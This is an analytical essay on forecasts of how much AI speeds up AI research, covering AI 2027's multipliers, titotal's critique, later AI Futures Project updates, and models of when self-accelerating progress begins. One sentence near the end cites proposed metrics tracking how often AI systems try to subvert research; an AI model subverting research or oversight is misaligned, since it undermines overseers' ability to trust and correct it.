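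The factor of 2.5 for staff quality comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland conducted between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who had worked or still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the 4 they had guessed beforehand. Because real companies already employ some excellent people, they assumed that going from the present staff to one where everyone matched the best researcher would bring half of this gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

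**Converting the interviews (24).** The third estimate starts from the interviewees' direct answer that overall AI progress would be about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a multiplier for algorithmic progress, since compute accounts for about half of AI progress. They then multiplied by the same factor of 2.5, because the interviewees had imagined copies of every employee instead of only the best ones. The result was 24, with an interval from 5 to 112.

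Kokotajlo and Lifland found it surprising that the last two methods agreed so closely, and settled on 25. But both methods use the 2.5 from the survey of eight, so an error in that number would shift both estimates in the same direction. Copies of the best researchers would share blind spots, yet only the step-by-step estimate includes a penalty for this, which roughly halves the result. With the same penalty, the interview estimate would be about 12.

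The interviewees were also guessing. Converted in the same way, their lowest answer implies a multiplier of 5 to 7 and their highest implies about 100. Everyone in these polls knows their own current work, but none of them has worked with 30 times the labour and no extra chips.

### How research taste produces the 250 and the 2,000

Once AI does all the work, more engineering skill adds little, so Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute further gains to research taste. Their eight respondents had also estimated that taste alone would make research go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best researcher's taste instead of the median researcher's. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, which gives 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10. Multiplying that by 25 gives 250.

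This step squares the survey answer, so the result is sensitive to small differences in that answer. An answer of 2 would have given a multiplier of 100, and an answer of 5 would have given 625. The step also assumes that each jump beyond the best human is worth as much as the jump from the median researcher to the best.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI could far surpass the best human researchers. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could learn at least 1,000 times as much from its experiments as the top researchers do from theirs. They see no sign that returns to skill diminish near the top of the human range, and they note that companies pay their best people much more than others. They also use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, they suppose that the best achievable research taste is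 as far above the greatest researchers' taste as theirs is above ordinary researchers'. They call this "highly speculative".

Taste can achieve only so much by avoiding failures. If one in ten of a team's experiments succeeds, an AI that picked only the successful ones would find ten times as many improvements with the same chips. To gain more than that, it would have to think of experiments more valuable than any the team would have tried. AI may well do that eventually, but a comparison between median and excellent researchers at one company is weak evidence of how much better such ideas could be.

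Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the jump to superintelligence is about 1.25 times as large as the jump to which they had just assigned a factor of 10. Most of the improvement is needed to surpass the best people in the whole field of AI instead of one company, and the rest to extend the AI's skill to every other kind of intellectual work. A jump of that size would multiply progress by about 18 (10^1.25). They expected diminishing returns and cut the 18 to 8, which raises the multiplier from 250 to 2,000.

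### How the multiplier sets the calendar

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the time between two milestones from the years that people alone would need and the multipliers at either end. In between, the multiplier rises by the same percentage for each equal amount of progress. If H is the human-only time, and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, then

calendar time = H / ln(m₂ / m₁) × (1 / m₁ − 1 / m₂)

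People alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. This would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years at a constant 25. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25 along the way, it takes about 0.4 years, or five months. Halving both multipliers doubles the time to 0.8 years.

The next table applies the formula to all three gaps. Its last column uses the lower figures above, 2.6 for the superhuman coder and 7 for the superhuman AI researcher, and keeps the later ratios of 10 and 8.

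| Gap | Human-only time | Calendar time with AI 2027's multipliers | With every multiplier halved | With multipliers of 2.6, 7, 70 and 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 0.40 years | 0.80 years | 0.98 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 0.30 years | 0.59 years | 1.06 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 0.16 years | 0.32 years | 0.57 years |
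| All three | 118 years | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

Even with the lower multipliers, more than a century of human research fits into less than three years. Using them therefore lengthens the forecast from about one year to a few, as long as the estimates of how long humans alone would take are right and the multiplier still rises tenfold and then eightfold.

Those human-only times also rest on guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that when AI first matches OpenBrain's median researcher, OpenBrain will have accumulated about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. They also assume that people would need five more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher, which raises the total stock of research by half. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so the stock has to grow by half and then by half again, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 years. Their 80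 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for this gap and from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years for the last one.

The largest multipliers have little effect on the dates, because most of the time passes while the multiplier is still low. If it never rose above 1,000, the last gap would take only about two and a half weeks longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly say that the story would go basically the same way with a ceiling of 1,000. The forecast therefore depends much more on the multipliers of 5 and 25 than on the 2,000.

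AI 2027's simulation did not vary the multipliers, which the report lists as a limitation. The published interval for superintelligence, from June 2027 to after 2100, therefore reflects uncertainty about how long humans alone would take, but not about the multipliers.

AI 2027 also reports estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who expected slower progress. Three of them gave a median of one year for the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years. They thought people alone would close the gap in a median of 11.5 years, which is faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. Dividing the medians is crude, but it suggests an average multiplier of about 12 over this gap, compared with about 63 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures.

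### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast, which predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. The multiplier affects that forecast too, because it brings the predicted date forward as it rises from its present value to the superhuman coder's.

titotal objected that the model had many parameters, few data to fit them to and little reason for its particular curves. One objection concerned the multiplier directly. Run backwards from 2025, the formula for its rise put the multiplier below 1 in earlier years, as though AI had been slowing research down. It implied a much larger speed-up since 2022 than the 3 to 30 per cent that Jurkovic himself attributed to the AI tools of 2022 to 2024.

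Lifland and Jurkovic later described a bug in this part of the model. They had meant the gain from AI, the multiplier minus one, to grow exponentially, but their code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. In their example, the multiplier is 1.1 today and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there it should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug made their median date about nine months later. It also removed the problem titotal found with the model's past values, because a gain that shrinks by a constant percentage going back in time stays above zero, so the multiplier stays above 1.

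In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters disagreed with most of the criticisms but conceded "important limitations and a few outright errors". When they fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, one version of the forecast, with Lifland's parameters, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. They argued that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that using both is better than using vibes alone. They compared their project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help planners prepare even though nobody can predict how the war would go.

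That defence justifies publishing a rough model, but it does not answer titotal's complaint that elaborate simulations make guesses look like research. A fix that moves the date by more than two years shows that the original median deserved little confidence. However, titotal examined only the timelines forecast. The multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 are derived in the takeoff forecast, where there are no past data to test the model against.

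### What the forecasters have changed since

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model of timelines and takeoff. It predicts smaller speed-ups before AI fully automates coding, partly because the group fixed the bug and partly because it estimated more cautiously how much AI helps before that point.

The group had also ignored that good ideas become harder to find. The old timelines model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The new one has diminishing returns, so a constant speed-up raises the growth rate at first, but the effect fades. Together, the diminishing returns and the smaller speed-ups made the expected arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later. The new model also includes experiment compute as an input, while the old one counted only labour, and this change added about another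 year.

The new model also makes a fast takeoff less certain. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the multiplier after full automation took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model, at median settings and with only research taste improving, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. Each doubling is still shorter than the last in 38 per cent of simulations, and 17 per cent of simulations are at least as fast as AI 2027. The new model also lets compute grow during the takeoff, which makes it faster.

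Later revisions have been smaller and have gone in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo changed his takeoff settings to make his predictions slightly faster. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds the time a company needs to train new models with its improved methods. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because a better method cannot help with research until a model has been trained with it.

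In August the group also compared AI 2027 with what had happened since. It estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, but that the speed-up of research was much further behind than the other measures. Part of the reason is that the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in 2025, when the scenario began, which meant the scenario's path had started too high. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats this as a real way in which events are behind schedule.

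The estimate of research taste has moved the other way. Lifland raised his median for the gap between a median and a top researcher from 3.7 to 4 after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, and Kokotajlo's estimate is also 4. Squaring 4 instead of 3.25 in the original calculation would raise the 250 to 400. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, saying in the title that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

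## What the estimates imply for the pace ahead

AI 2027's multipliers were guesses about systems that nobody had built. The AI Futures Project now starts from the speed-up people report today, and its forecasts have moved by years as its view of that speed-up changed. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which has smaller early speed-ups, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. The AI Futures Project reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

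### Extrapolating coding uplift

These dates are for the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project used to forecast its arrival from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and people disagree sharply about whether the trend will steepen. In August 2026 the group began giving most weight to coding uplift instead, because it is easier to estimate how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

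The method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate. The wait is the number of doublings still needed times the length of each:

months to go = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

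Kokotajlo treats METR's measured speed-up of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on uplift today. Anthropic's staff surveys give a doubling time of about two months, but Mythos Preview arrived ahead of the company's long-term trend. If it had arrived on trend, the figure would be about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the doubling is slower. The group's full model puts the finishing line at 32, but he lowers it to 20 because AI can replace people at some coding tasks even when it does them less efficiently.

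The next table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |

The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time than to today's gain or the gain needed. If the doubling time is twice as long, the wait doubles, but if today's gain is half as large or the gain needed is twice as large, the wait grows by only one doubling, or five months. However, estimates of today's gain vary far more than estimates of its growth. They range from 0.04 to 3, a 75-fold difference that moves the date by as much as two and a half years. A forecaster who thinks uplift is only 1.2 but the gain doubles every 3.5 months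 still expects an Automated Coder in 23 months, about as soon as Kokotajlo does.

Anthropic's informal staff polls offer a rough check on the growth rate. Staff reported an uplift of about 4 in March 2026 and about 12 in October. The reported gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore rose from 3 to 11 in seven months, doubling roughly every 3.7 months. Taken literally, an uplift of 12 would put Anthropic less than one doubling away from no longer needing its engineers, but the polls are weak evidence and few people would draw that conclusion from them.

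The full model allows the doubling time to shorten as AI takes over more kinds of coding task. The group also runs it with two other yardsticks, time horizon and company revenue. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three yardsticks gave him nearly the same date. But they share an author, and the group admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored parameters that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

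Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and cut its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 to 60 per cent. Lifland also leans towards a later date than the model, because he expects errors that nobody has spotted and thinks a shortage of good data could slow progress. Halstead saw one reason to expect an Automated Coder sooner in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable outcomes. However, Opus 5 scored near chance when Baig and colleagues compared its preferences with researchers'.

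All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for events like Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

Even a 20-fold coding uplift may not speed up progress much. If coding is 40 per cent of what staff contribute, labour and chips have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the progress multiplier is only 1.8. Progress will keep accelerating after that only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner.

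### When progress accelerates by itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this happens. Their model uses ordinary elasticities, which differ from the elasticity of substitution. An ordinary elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If raising the number of researchers by 1 per cent raises discoveries by 0.4 per cent, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.4.

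In the model, better algorithms affect the flow of new improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse, and they produce more capable AI, which helps to find it. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or compute, if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new improvements) > 1

where each effect is an elasticity. The dividing line is 1 because of how percentage growth works. If algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient and the flow of improvements rises by more than 1 per cent, efficiency grows at a faster percentage rate than before. If the flow rises by less, growth slows.

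Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so a burst of progress fades. If AI were twice as useful to research, the total would be 1.2, and each gain would lead to a larger one. Without help from AI, this would happen only if the direct effect alone exceeded 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so steady progress there has required ever more researchers.

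In this model, fully automating research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability reaching infinity in a finite time, from acceleration, which can sustain itself for a while and then stop.

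### The 15 per cent threshold

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms that must exceed 1.

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two to three times a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3 times, so they assume that effort also triples. The return is therefore 1, which means that a lab needs 1 per cent more effort for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency just to keep its pace.
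- **How much capability better algorithms bring.** They assume that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as the equivalent extra compute would. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the elasticity is about 6.5, with capability defined so that one point is one unit of its logarithm. A tripling of efficiency then adds about 7 points and a tenfold gain about 15.
- **How much research effort each point of capability adds.** Nobody has measured this, so they solve for the value that makes the product equal 1, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

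One more point on the index takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, and research then becomes about 15 per cent harder. The next point arrives just as fast if the improved model adds 15 per cent to the lab's research effort, and sooner if it adds more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 per cent to maintain the pace.

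They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point, based on a fourfold uplift spread over the 16 index points gained since February 2025. The calculation uses the score of Opus 4.8 but the uplift that staff reported for a different model, Mythos Preview. With a return of 1, the product is 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, for the reasons given earlier, and a lower one would put the loop further below the threshold. But it is also an average over a long period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

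A more recent estimate depends heavily on how fast Anthropic's models improved. Reported uplift tripled from March to October 2026. If the index rose at 15 points a year over that period, uplift grew by about 13 per cent per point, not far below the threshold. If it rose 1.9 times as fast, as METR found on Anthropic's own index, uplift grew by about 7 per cent per point. Both figures rest on staff reports, and the gain in total research effort would be smaller.

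In their research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out but find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The calibration also leaves out the effect of revenue and investment. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts investment, which buys more chips, and that loop could push progress past the threshold even if the research loop alone does not. The investment loop is slower and can meet resistance outside the labs. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

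### How fast research gets harder

The 15 per cent depends on the return to research, and other estimates of that return differ widely. The best-known come from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research and the stock of chips stopped growing.

They explain their answer with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows. At the break-even point of four papers, twice as many as before, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same. The return to research, r, is the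 number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and it equals 1 at break-even.

Eth and Davidson collected central estimates from several fields:

| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
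| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give the most weight to the image recognition figure, though it covers only the compute needed to train a model, not to run one. It also leaves out gains from better prompting and fine-tuning and from new abilities, each of which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess for r in AI software is therefore 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for testing new ideas. At the low end, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the last, and at the high end it takes about 70 per cent as long.

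Their r is nearly the same quantity as the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' model, so it can replace the value of 1 used in that calibration.

| Return to research | Gain in research effort that each index point must bring |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 per cent |
| 1 | 15 per cent |
| 1.4 | 11 per cent |
| 2 | 8 per cent |

The estimated 9 per cent per point is below the threshold in the first three rows and above it in the last. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself holds only if the return is below about 1.8, or below about 3.6 if staff uplift adds only half as much to total research effort.

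Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of training is counted. With research effort still tripling, the return would be 2.1 and the loop would already be over the threshold. The index is a reason to doubt this estimate. With compute also tripling, tenfold algorithmic progress should raise the frontier by about 22 points a year, and threefold progress by about 14. The frontier has risen by 14 to 16 points a year, so a tenfold pace would fit only if the index misses much of the improvement.

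Even with a return (r) below 1, software would still improve quickly in the year after AI takes over all research. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month at the time of the takeover. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. That is perhaps comparable to today's total rate of progress, including hardware, but from a far more capable starting point.

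Naam thinks the loop is further from sustaining itself and would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The staff's fourfold uplift implies a smaller gap, but Redwood Research's spring estimate of labour uplift, 1.55, does imply one that large. Spread over the same 16 points, it gives under 3 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be about 5.6 times stronger, or 11 times if only half of that gain reaches research output. Much of the disagreement between Naam and the more worried forecasters may therefore come from their views of how much AI helps staff today.

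### The odds forecasters gave

METR ran a forecasting pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

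That would be a threefold acceleration of all AI progress, including the part from chips. With compute still growing at its old rate, it would require a multiplier of 5 if algorithms account for half of progress, or 4 if they account for two thirds. To end before 2029, the two-year period would also have to begin before 2027.

The median probability given to a threefold acceleration was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI was already outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 per cent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected AI to saturate that benchmark by 2027. The groups differed more when they imagined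 a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the study then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Some also seem to have understood "threefold acceleration" differently from METR. The participants answered before Mythos Preview and the faster pace that METR later measured at Anthropic, so their estimates are more useful as a record of opinion in 2025 than as current odds.

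### Why growth matters more than size

If one lab has a constant progress multiplier of 2, and another starts at 1.2 but doubles its gain above 1 every five months, the second lab catches up in total progress after about 20 months. After 30 months, the first has made five years' worth of progress at the unaided pace and the second has made ten, even though a survey at the start would have ranked the first lab ahead.

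A gain cannot keep doubling forever, and if chips limit the second lab's multiplier to 2, that lab never overtakes the first. The outcome depends on whether each improvement in AI raises the multiplier further, and by how much.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this into a single number, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

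Suppose one step of progress could make research 20 per cent more productive, but half of that gain is lost in review, testing and training, leaving 10 per cent. If the same step makes further progress 12 per cent harder, the ratio of realised gain to added difficulty is 0.83, and the effect shrinks with each generation of models. If 70 per cent of the gain survived, the realised gain would be 14 per cent, the ratio would be 1.17 and the effect would grow.

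More chips or staff speed up both sides of this fraction without changing the ratio. A rich lab can therefore progress rapidly with a ratio below 1, and a slower lab can have a ratio above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI progress is feeding on itself. By that standard, the faster trend at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, even if AI caused most of it. Settling it would require measuring how much each generation of models helps build the next.

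In his model, an extra gain is multiplied by the reproduction number at most once per development cycle. With a number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it grows by at most half every six months, however many chips the lab has. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats the time each loop takes as pivotal. It argues that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Shorter training runs would speed up the loop, and Eth and Davidson expect labs to use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training.

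Labs also learn from each other. If each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.8 and passes on another 0.3 to its rival through papers, tools and people who change jobs, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. The industry could then sustain an acceleration that neither lab could sustain alone, and measurements at a single company would miss this.

### What labs could publish

Cunningham and colleagues identify three unknowns as the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside labs, how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and AI agents, and how much models contribute to research. Even a few new figures would help. For example, knowing the training compute of models released since 2024 would narrow estimates of the return to research. Spending totals need a suitable price index, because chips get cheaper quickly while wages do not.

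Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI-written work contains defects and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Others would be directly relevant to the multiplier.

| What a lab could report | Which guess it would narrow | Difficulty | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, year by year | Pace of algorithmic progress | Easy to moderate | Low to moderate |
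| Staff hours by activity | Share of the work that AI speeds up | Moderate, with privacy concerns | Low to moderate |
| Number and seniority of researchers, by team | Growth of research labour | Easy to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between activities | Compute for experiments and for AI agents | Fairly easy | Suits confidential reporting |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Relative weight of labour and chips | Fairly easy | Suits confidential reporting |
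| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Labour uplift | Moderate and costly | Low to moderate |

Each metric can mislead. Headcount may stay high or even rise as AI takes over tasks, because people become more valuable at the tasks it cannot do. Staff may stop reporting a gain once they no longer think of the automated task as their job. A rise in efficiency could come from bigger training runs rather than from AI's help. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together, with governments collecting the sensitive ones in confidence and perhaps publishing industry totals.

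The feedback loop depends on how much a slightly better model helps, but most trials compare people who have AI with people who do not. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial in which some researchers get a newer model and others keep an older one. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a gain of 15 per cent from a gain of 9 per cent, and METR's second experiment could not distinguish even a speed-up of 1.18 from no effect. If they were five points apart, about four months of progress, it would have to distinguish a doubling of research productivity from a gain of about 54 per cent. A lab with a few hundred researchers could plausibly do that if it measured finished research and gave both groups the same chips.
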